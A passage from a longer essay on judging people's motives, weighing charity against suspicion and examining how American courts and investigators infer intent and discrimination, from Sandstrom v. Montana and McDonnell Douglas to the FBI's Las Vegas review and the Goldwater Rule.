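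In *Correspondence Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, observes that if we see a stranger kick a vending machine, we think he is an angry person, but when we kick one ourselves, we blame the late bus and the machine that has swallowed our lunch money for the second day running. *Are Your Enemies Innately Evil?*, from the same year, applies this to people who have done terrible things. Yudkowsky argues from probability rather than kindness. Because very unusual dispositions are rare, an observer should first ask what an ordinary person might have believed that would lead them to act this way. He argues that the hijackers of September 2001 were dying for what they thought was right, not because they hated freedom. He adds that understanding an attacker doesn't mean excusing him, and that it may still be necessary to kill him.

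The point about probability is sound, but an ordinary disposition with a bizarre belief is not always likelier than an unusual disposition. Both are rare, and an observer has to compare how rare each one is. Yudkowsky also goes too far when he says that anyone who looks for motives that make the enemy look bad will end up "flat wrong". People can see themselves as heroes and still hate, because they believe that the people they hate deserve it. Palestinians in the survey rated their side's hatred almost as high as its love. The advice is more useful for thinking of explanations that an angry observer would overlook than for predicting which one is true.

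### The case for expecting hidden motives

In *Assume Bad Faith* (2023), Zack Davis argues that people who presume good faith have the facts wrong. He defines bad faith as having real reasons that differ from one's apparent ones, whether or not one means harm. A soldier who waves a white flag and then shoots acts in bad faith, but a uniformed soldier who shoots at the enemy does not. Davis thinks that hidden motives are everywhere, because people evolved to persuade others and persuade best when they believe their own stories.

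Davis's evidence is how disagreements end. If two friends remember different dates for a concert and one has just checked the website, the other gives way at once. Political arguments can go on for years, so he infers that the people in them want something besides the right answer. He imagines a factory owner and an environmentalist arguing before a regulator about whether a gas makes birds sad. The owner wants to build on a wetland and the environmentalist wants to stop him, and neither cares much about the gas.

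Readers of the essay objected that honest people can also disagree for a long time if they start from different assumptions, as the onlookers who disagreed about the suspended protesters did. Political questions are also harder to look up than concert dates. But Davis's advice does not depend on how common bad faith is. He recommends answering the argument and ignoring the motive or, if that fails, naming a specific motive that the other person can dispute, such as "You want the wetland." A general charge of bad faith usually ends the conversation.

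Charity also has risks. Ballantyne and Ditto warn that someone who knows you follow Hanlon's razor can pretend to be incompetent. Hoffman, in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017), argues that people can mislead others systematically without ever deciding to. A company that keeps testing advertisements and runs whichever sells best will end up making false claims if false claims sell. Hoffman argues that a community that demands unambiguous evidence before defending itself will attract more of this behaviour. He also thinks people would not be so quick to suspect bad intent if it were rare. One reader replied that people may suspect it because accusing a rival is useful and needs little evidence, in which case the suspicion would be common even if bad intent were rare.

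Hoffman was answering Nate Soares, who calls the expectation that others mean well a public good. Soares limits the claim that almost everyone means well to small communities where people already trust each other. The share of people who mean well can be very different elsewhere, and can change. Wikipedia's *Postulate absence of malice*, an essay for the encyclopedia's volunteer editors, notes that the more reputable the site becomes, the more various interests stand to gain by corrupting it. The essay asks editors only to think of a way somebody could have made a bad change without malice, and to describe it on the page's discussion board.

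### Comparing the costs of the two mistakes

How suspicious to be depends on the cost of each mistake as well as on the probability of malice. Let W be the cost of treating an innocent person as malicious, and M the cost of treating a malicious person as innocent, each compared with having judged correctly. If p is the probability of malice, suspicion is the better policy when

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which is the same as p > W / (W + M)

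Suppose a company receives an email from a supplier asking it to pay £10,000 into a new bank account. Telephoning the supplier to check costs £10 of somebody's time. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 0.1 per cent, so the company should do it every time. But the company should be over 90 per cent sure before announcing that the supplier is a fraud, if wrongly accusing an honest supplier would cost £90,000 in damages and lost business and keeping quiet about a fraudulent one would cost £10,000.

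As with the babysitter who once shook a child, the evidence justifies a precaution but not an accusation. Much of the disagreement between defenders and critics of good faith comes from treating these as one decision. An observer can speak politely to someone they think quite likely has a hidden motive, or ask for a receipt from someone they think very unlikely to have one.

Both mistakes can get worse with repetition. A person whom others exploit loses more each time and teaches other people that exploiting them is safe. A person wrongly accused of malice tends to become hostile, according to the Wikipedia essay, and the accuser can then cite that hostility as evidence. Israelis who ascribed more hatred and less love to Palestinians were less willing to negotiate, with a correlation of 0.23, and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal. But people who oppose a deal for other reasons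 may be quicker to see hatred, so the survey doesn't show that suspicion made people less willing to negotiate or support a deal.

People are also more likely to discover misplaced trust than misplaced suspicion, because someone who lends money to a cheat usually finds out, while someone who refuses to lend to an honest person never learns that he would have repaid it. Suspicious people therefore get less evidence against their suspicions, unless they keep some contact with the people they suspect. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers identify a simple way to soften deep political divides*, reports that people who read or watch the media of a rival political or religious group tend to feel more connected to its members and to think that the group dislikes them less. People who already feel connected may be more willing to follow that media, but reading an opponent's newspaper is one of the few ways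 to check a suspicion without risking being cheated.

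## How courts and investigators establish motive

Jurors in a discrimination trial have to decide whether race was the reason for a dismissal, often years afterwards, and the person who knows best has a strong reason to deny it. Judges and legislators have therefore made rules about which inferences jurors may draw from an act and who has to prove what. American courts have explained their reasons for these rules at particular length.

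### Proving intent without proving motive

In 1976 an 18-year-old in Montana, David Sandstrom, confessed to killing Annie Jessen. Prosecutors charged him with deliberate homicide, which Montana law defined as causing a death "purposely or knowingly". They had to prove that state of mind but not why he killed her, just as the English court in *Inglis* did not need the mother's reasons. Sandstrom's lawyer argued that he had killed Jessen neither purposely nor knowingly, because of a personality disorder made worse by alcohol. The judge told the jurors that the law presumes people intend the "ordinary consequences" of their voluntary acts, and they convicted him.

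In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this instruction was unconstitutional. The prosecution has to prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a reasonable juror could have thought that the instruction established intent, or required Sandstrom to disprove it. Montana replied that he had needed only to produce some evidence to the contrary, but nobody had told the jurors so. Montana also suggested that the jurors might have found that he killed "knowingly", which the presumption arguably did not affect. The Court answered that they had given only a general verdict, so nobody could know whether they had done this.

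Jurors may still infer intent from an act if they find the inference convincing, and it usually is. Someone who fires a gun at another person's chest from a metre away almost always means to hurt them. A presumption treats this as always true, which makes the defendant's evidence irrelevant. It is unclear how much the wording affects jurors. Justice Rehnquist, who agreed with the result, doubted that Sandstrom's jury had noticed the difference between "infer" and "presume". In a later Supreme Court case from Connecticut, the trial judge had told jurors in a single sentence that they could infer intent from conduct and that the law conclusively presumed it.

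Motive matters more in court when the law sets longer sentences for some motives. In December 1994 Charles Apprendi fired several shots into the home of a Black family who had recently moved into a white neighbourhood in New Jersey. According to the police, he said he did not want them there because they were Black. He later withdrew the statement and blamed drink, and witnesses testified that he had no reputation for racial bias. The judge believed the police officer, found it more likely than not that Apprendi had meant to intimidate the family because of their race, and sentenced him to 12 years, two more than the usual maximum. The Supreme Court overturned the sentence in 2000 because a jury had to make that finding beyond reasonable doubt.

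The witnesses' testimony about Apprendi's reputation was evidence about whether he had a lasting antipathy, but the judge had to decide what Apprendi wanted on one particular night.

### Why courts keep out a defendant's past

If a man accused of burglary has an earlier burglary conviction, Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars prosecutors in American federal courts from using the earlier crime to argue that he is the kind of person who commits burglary and therefore probably committed this one. The ban covers other wrongs and acts as well as crimes.

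The committee that drafted the rules explained that evidence of character usually proves little and lets jurors reward good people and punish bad ones regardless of what happened. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson had accepted that character was relevant but cited the common objection that it would "weigh too much with the jury". Some experimental evidence supports this objection. In 1985 Roselle Wissler and Michael Saks found that mock jurors convicted more often if they knew the defendant had a previous conviction for the same crime, even when a judge had told them to consider it only in deciding whether to believe the defendant's testimony.

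An earlier conviction can also mislead jurors if the police used it to find the suspect. If detectives begin by questioning everybody nearby who has a conviction for burglary, every suspect they find this way will have one, whether guilty or innocent. Jurors who then treat the conviction as further evidence of guilt count it twice.

Evidence rules let prosecutors use a defendant's past acts to show motive or intent, among other purposes. If they accuse a man of murdering the only witness to his earlier burglary, they can tell the jury about the burglary because it explains why he would want the witness dead. The argument doesn't depend on what sort of person he is.

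Other acts can also show that something was no accident. In England, George Joseph Smith's wife drowned in her bath in 1912. Over the next two and a half years, two more women drowned in their baths soon after going through a marriage ceremony with him, and he stood to gain money each time. At his trial for the first death in 1915, the judge let the jury hear about the other two. Three accidental drownings would have been an extraordinary coincidence. The women's wills and insurance policies suggested his motive.

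Motive is harder to distinguish from character when the supposed motive is a lasting attitude. *The Misuse of Rule 404(b) on the Issue of Intent* criticises arguments that an employer who once showed a discriminatory mindset must have acted on it in a later decision, and concludes that this kind of "motive" differs from character only semantically. This seems right, because a hostile mindset is a disposition, and jurors have to assume that the employer acted on it again. The witness to the burglary, by contrast, gave the burglar a reason for one particular killing.

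In *Character Assassination* (2018), the law professors Daniel Capra and Liesa Richter write that prosecutors use the exceptions in Rule 404(b) to introduce past misdeeds in criminal trials every day. A 2020 amendment requires prosecutors to explain in advance which permitted purpose the evidence serves and how. Congress has also lifted the ban in sexual assault and child molestation cases, so prosecutors can argue directly that a person who committed such a crime before probably did so again. Studies of reoffending suggest that such evidence has some weight, though less than many jurors may think.

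### Inferring discrimination from a rejection

American discrimination law deals with a problem much like the one facing the applicant and the landlord. Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, worked for the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas until it laid him off in 1964. He believed the company was racist, and he and other protesters blocked the roads to its plant with their cars during the morning rush. When the company advertised for mechanics the following year, Green applied, but it rejected him, citing this protest and a later one at which somebody chained shut the door of an office building.

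In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out how someone in Green's position could prove a hidden motive.

1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer then has to give a legitimate reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant gets a chance to show that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

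In the first step, the applicant has to rule out the two most common reasons employers reject people, which are that there is no vacancy and that the person is not qualified. In a 1978 case, *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters*, the Court explained that businesses seldom act without any reason, so when nobody can find a legitimate one, an illegitimate one becomes more likely. Observers make the same assumption, that people behave roughly sensibly, when they infer someone's goal from their path through a maze. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), courts also use the three steps in housing cases, so an American applicant could bring such a case against our landlord.

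For the third step, the Court considered it especially relevant whether the company had kept or rehired white employees whose acts against it were comparably serious. Green could also point to how the company had treated him before, how it had reacted to his lawful protests, and its hiring statistics, although the Court warned that general figures might not explain a particular decision. The comparison with white employees is useful because the stated reason applies equally to both and only race differs.

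The Court acknowledged in a footnote that nobody could readily test whether joining an illegal protest showed that Green would be an irresponsible employee. It still accepted his participation as a legitimate reason, because the protest was serious and had targeted the company. An employer may therefore predict a person's conduct from one past act, which a prosecutor usually may not do. The trial court only had to decide whether the protest was the company's real reason, and it ruled against Green when it reheard the case.

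### When the stated reason is false

Showing that an employer's explanation is untrue does not show what the real reason was. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a halfway house in Missouri, had a satisfactory record until he got a new boss in 1984. Within months, his managers had suspended, demoted and sacked him. The trial judge found that their stated reasons were not the real ones. They had disciplined only Hicks for mistakes his subordinates made and overlooked worse violations by his colleagues, and Hicks's boss had provoked the quarrel that led to his dismissal.

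Yet the judge ruled against Hicks. He thought Hicks had proved a "crusade" to get rid of him, but not that its motive was racial rather than personal. Two Black people had sat on the board that recommended disciplining him, and his managers had not disciplined the Black subordinates who made the mistakes. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that a judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but does not have to. The dissenters objected that employers would benefit from giving false evidence and employees would have to disprove reasons nobody had put forward.

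The majority's logic is sound, because employers can lie to hide favouritism, a grudge or incompetence as well as racism. But a false explanation should still raise the probability of discrimination, since an employer with an innocent reason would usually give it. The size of the increase depends on what else the employer might want to hide.

Courts can sometimes tell two possible motives apart by finding people to whom only one would apply. In *Domanic v. Christian Brothers Automotive Corporation* (September 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a chain of repair shops that grants franchises only to Christians. The chain had rejected Evan Domanic, who is Jewish by both ancestry and religion. He sued under a statute that prohibits racial but not religious discrimination, so he had to show that the company had rejected him for his ancestry. At least two of its more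 than 250 franchisees were ethnic Jews who professed Christianity. The court found no evidence that the policy was a cover for ethnic discrimination and dismissed the claim.

Investigators can also create the comparison they need. Fair-housing campaigners send out pairs of testers who differ in race and pretend to be looking for a home. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the company told a Black tester on four occasions that it had no flats available, but told a white tester that it did. The Supreme Court allowed the Black tester to sue, even though she had never intended to rent a flat.

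Such a test can show that race made a difference, but not why. An agent might turn Black applicants away because she dislikes them, or because she thinks the other tenants would complain. American law generally treats both as discrimination, so a court can find discrimination without finding dislike. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, a plaintiff need only show that race was a "motivating factor", even if the employer had other motives too.

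### One remark at work

Ann Hopkins was up for partnership at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse in 1982. One partner advised her to take "a course at charm school", and another told her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. When her case reached the Supreme Court in 1989, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed that this was strong evidence, because the people deciding on her partnership had made such comments while deciding. O'Connor distinguished these comments from "stray remarks in the workplace", including remarks by people who had no part in the decision and remarks unrelated to it.

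Lower courts developed this into the stray remarks doctrine. Under one version, from the Fifth Circuit, a remark could prove discrimination by itself only if it concerned the protected trait, was made close in time to the decision, came from someone with authority over the decision, and was about the decision. These are sensible tests of how much a remark reveals. The dinner guest's joke was some evidence of antipathy, but even knowing for certain that a manager felt antipathy would not show that he sacked a particular person because of it.

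Judges misapply the doctrine when they use it to disregard remarks altogether. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a manager had told a 57-year-old supervisor that he was "too damn old" to do his job. An appeals court discounted the remark because the manager had not made it while discussing the dismissal. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, since the jury also had evidence that the company's stated reason was false. In *Ortiz v. Werner Enterprises* (2016), another appeals court told judges to consider all the evidence together, "in a single pile". Probability theory supports this, since several weak but independent pieces of evidence can be strong together.

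The meaning of a remark can be uncertain too. In *Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006), a plant manager had called two Black employees "boy". The appeals court held that the word was not evidence of bias unless he had added a racial label. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and said that the meaning could depend on context, tone of voice, local custom and historical usage. A transcript preserves very little of this, so a judge who reads one is less able to tell what the remark meant than the people who heard it.

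### The *Ames* decision and base rates

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, applied for a management job at Ohio's Department of Youth Services in 2019. The department gave the job to a lesbian, then demoted Ames and put a gay man in her old post. Five federal appeals courts, including the one that heard her case, had an extra requirement for majority-group plaintiffs at the first step of *McDonnell Douglas*. These plaintiffs had to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. They could use statistics showing a pattern, or evidence that a member of the minority group had made the decision. Ames had neither, and the court ruled against her.

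In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that because Title VII protects "any individual", the standard of proof could not depend on the individual's group. The Court did not decide whether the department had discriminated against Ames, and returned the case to the lower courts.

The rejected rule in effect wrote a base rate into the law. Its supporters assumed that employers rarely discriminate against majorities, which would make the same facts weaker evidence of discrimination when the plaintiff belongs to a majority. An observer who cared only about accuracy would want to know whether that assumption is true. Justice Clarence Thomas disputed it in a separate opinion, citing employers' diversity programmes. He also pointed out that courts could not consistently say who counted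 as a majority. Women, for example, are a majority of Americans but a minority of construction workers.

The Court based its decision on the statute, not on how common each kind of discrimination is. If the rates differ, the presumption at the first step will be right more often for some groups than for others. The law allows this because people are entitled to equal treatment as individuals. The first step also creates only a presumption, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts can still consider background circumstances as evidence.

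Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, also criticised the three steps themselves, arguing that they lead courts to draw artificial lines between direct and circumstantial evidence and fit badly with cases in which an employer had several motives. The Supreme Court has so far left the steps in place, declining to reconsider them in January 2026 (Gurrieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Down Chance To Review McDonnell Douglas*) and again that autumn (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*).

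### The Las Vegas inquiry

Investigators who are not preparing for a trial can look for a motive without following these rules. On 1 October 2017 Stephen Paddock fired more than 1,000 rounds from a hotel room on the 32nd floor into a crowd at an open-air concert in Las Vegas. He killed 58 people and then himself. The local police published a 187-page report the following August without finding a motive. The FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit assembled a panel of experts in fields including psychiatry, threat assessment and law. The panel spent nearly 12 months reviewing the evidence that both agencies had gathered, including Paddock's upbringing, relationships and medical history. In January 2019 the FBI published the panel's ten findings in the three-page *Key Findings of the Behavioral Analysis Unit's Las Vegas Review Panel*.

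The panel had a lot of evidence of Paddock's intentions, and concluded that he meant to kill many people and then die. He had spent a year buying guns and ammunition, researched police tactics and ballistics, and inspected possible sites in person. He used cameras to watch for approaching police and brought the revolver with which he shot himself. The panel found no sign that he had planned to escape.

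Investigators could also rule out some motives. They found no link to any political or religious cause, and no grievance against the hotel, the festival or the victims. Paddock had considered other sites, which a man with a grudge against one hotel would have had little reason to do. Together, these findings suggest that he chose this site because it gave him a clear view of a dense crowd.

Finding a positive motive was harder, and the panel concluded that there was "no single or clear motivating factor". Paddock had left no note, video or manifesto, had apparently told nobody about his plan, and had hidden his thoughts all his life. But the panel thought that he wanted to control how he died as his health and finances declined. It also thought that he wanted infamy, influenced by the memory of his father, a bank robber who had once been on the FBI's most wanted list.

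A finding of "no single" motive means that Paddock had several motives, whereas "no clear" motive means that investigators could not tell what his motives were. The panel supported the first finding by pointing out that such attackers usually have a mixture of motives, but without evidence about Paddock's thoughts, this base rate cannot show that he was typical.

Some of the suggested motives have better support than others. The revolver and the lack of an escape plan are strong evidence that he wanted to die. The published findings contain no comparable evidence that he wanted infamy, such as something he said or wrote, and a man who wanted to be notorious might have left a message. The panel also called the attack consistent with his lack of empathy and his habit of devoting himself to projects. Many people who never hurt anyone fit that description, and the panel made this judgement already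 knowing what he had done. It noted that other attackers studied by the FBI had experienced an average of 3.6 sources of stress, but the findings include no comparable figure for people who were not attackers.

News organisations drew opposite headlines from the same three pages. WGBH's *FBI Finds No Motive in Las Vegas Shooting, Closes Investigation* (2019) reported that there was no motive, whereas the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported in its headline that the gunman had sought infamy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the head of the FBI's Las Vegas office had told the Associated Press the attack was "all about" causing the most damage and becoming infamous. This is much more definite than the panel's wording. In 2023 the FBI released interview notes in which another gambler said Paddock had been angry about how casinos treated big spenders. The gambler thought this could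 have caused the attack, but the police still said they had found no motive.

### Judging public figures from a distance

The panel had to assess Paddock without interviewing him. American psychiatrists have an ethical rule against doing this publicly with living people. The rule grew out of the 1964 presidential election, when the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, 657 said he was, and 571 said they did not know enough to answer. Some of the published replies diagnosed him, though the writers had never met him. Goldwater sued the magazine and its editor for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

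In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater Rule. Psychiatrists may discuss mental health in general, but it is unethical for them to give a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. In 2017 the association's ethics committee clarified that the rule covers opinions on a person's behaviour and speech as well as diagnoses. The reasons for the rule include the risk of error, the person's lack of consent, and the harm to patients who see psychiatric labels used as insults.

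Courts have been more tolerant than the American Psychiatric Association of psychiatrists who assess people they haven't examined. At Thomas Barefoot's murder trial in Texas, two psychiatrists who had never examined him told the jury that he would be dangerous in future. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of dangerousness were wrong about two times out of three. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Court allowed the testimony, reasoning that the other side could challenge it before the jury. The association expelled Grigson in 1995 for making diagnoses without examining people and claiming certainty about their future behaviour.

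In 2018 the psychologists Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam argued that the Goldwater Rule was outdated. They disputed its assumption that an interview is always better evidence than public conduct. People can lie in interviews or lack insight into themselves, and research suggests that interviews often add little to records and the reports of people who know the person well. For a politician, there may be decades of speeches and decisions to study, as well as testimony from colleagues. Lilienfeld and his colleagues still recommended caution, but they thought specialists could sometimes judge public figures validly from a distance, and that the public might benefit from hearing those judgments.

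The studies of strangers and acquaintances support part of this argument, since years of varied conduct should reveal more about someone's lasting traits than an hour in a consulting room. But a politician's public conduct is a selected sample, because advisers write the speeches and opponents circulate the worst clips. A politician who insults immigrants at a rally may hate them or want votes, and either motive would produce the same speech. Private records or former aides could help distinguish the two, as could an interview if the politician answered honestly.

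The *Fact* survey also relied on psychiatrists who chose to reply, a problem that more evidence about Goldwater would not have fixed. Fewer than one in ten of the psychiatrists it approached declared him unfit, and those with strong political opinions were probably more likely to reply. Even if specialists can judge accurately from public conduct, the ones who volunteer to do so may not be the most accurate. An accurate assessment would still be open to the objection that the person never agreed to it.

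### How often are the verdicts right?

Courts and investigators look at far more evidence than most observers, and their methods for separating motives are often good. But there is seldom an independent record of the defendant's motive to check a verdict against. DNA tests have shown that juries convicted many innocent people, but they can show only who committed a crime, not why. No laboratory test could show whether Hicks's boss disliked him personally or because he was Black.

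It is easier to measure whether judges and juries agree than whether they are right. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided, and the judges agreed with the jury about three-quarters of the time. But judge and jury had heard the same evidence and could have made the same mistake. Appeals are no better as a check, because appeal courts mostly ask whether the trial followed the law and whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), for example, the US Supreme Court overturned Sandstrom's conviction without deciding what he had intended.

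Civil verdicts would often be wrong even if juries judged the evidence perfectly, because an American jury in a discrimination case has to decide only whether the claim is more likely true than not. If jurors were rightly 60 per cent sure in each of ten cases, they would find for the employee every time and be wrong in about four, but newspapers would report all ten as findings of discrimination.

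The cases that reach a verdict are also unusual. Many employers settle when the evidence against them is strong, and many rejected applicants never learn enough to sue. How often courts infer discrimination is therefore a poor guide to how often it occurs. Testers can repeatedly measure how a group of landlords treats applicants. If they visited the landlord who refused our applicant, they might find that he now refuses every foreigner, but he could still have refused the applicant in March because of his nephew.
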